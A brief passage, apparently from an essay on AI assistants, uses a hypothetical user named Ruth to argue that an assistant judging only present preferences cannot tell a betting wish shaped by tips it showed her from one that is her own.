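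When the betting tips prompt Ruth's request, she may sound exactly as she does when she wants to bet with her friends, and she may give the same reasons. An assistant that looks only at her present preferences will treat the two requests alike, however carefully it asks about them or weighs them. To treat them differently, it would need a record of what it had shown her since January and an estimate of what she would have wanted in June if she hadn't seen it.
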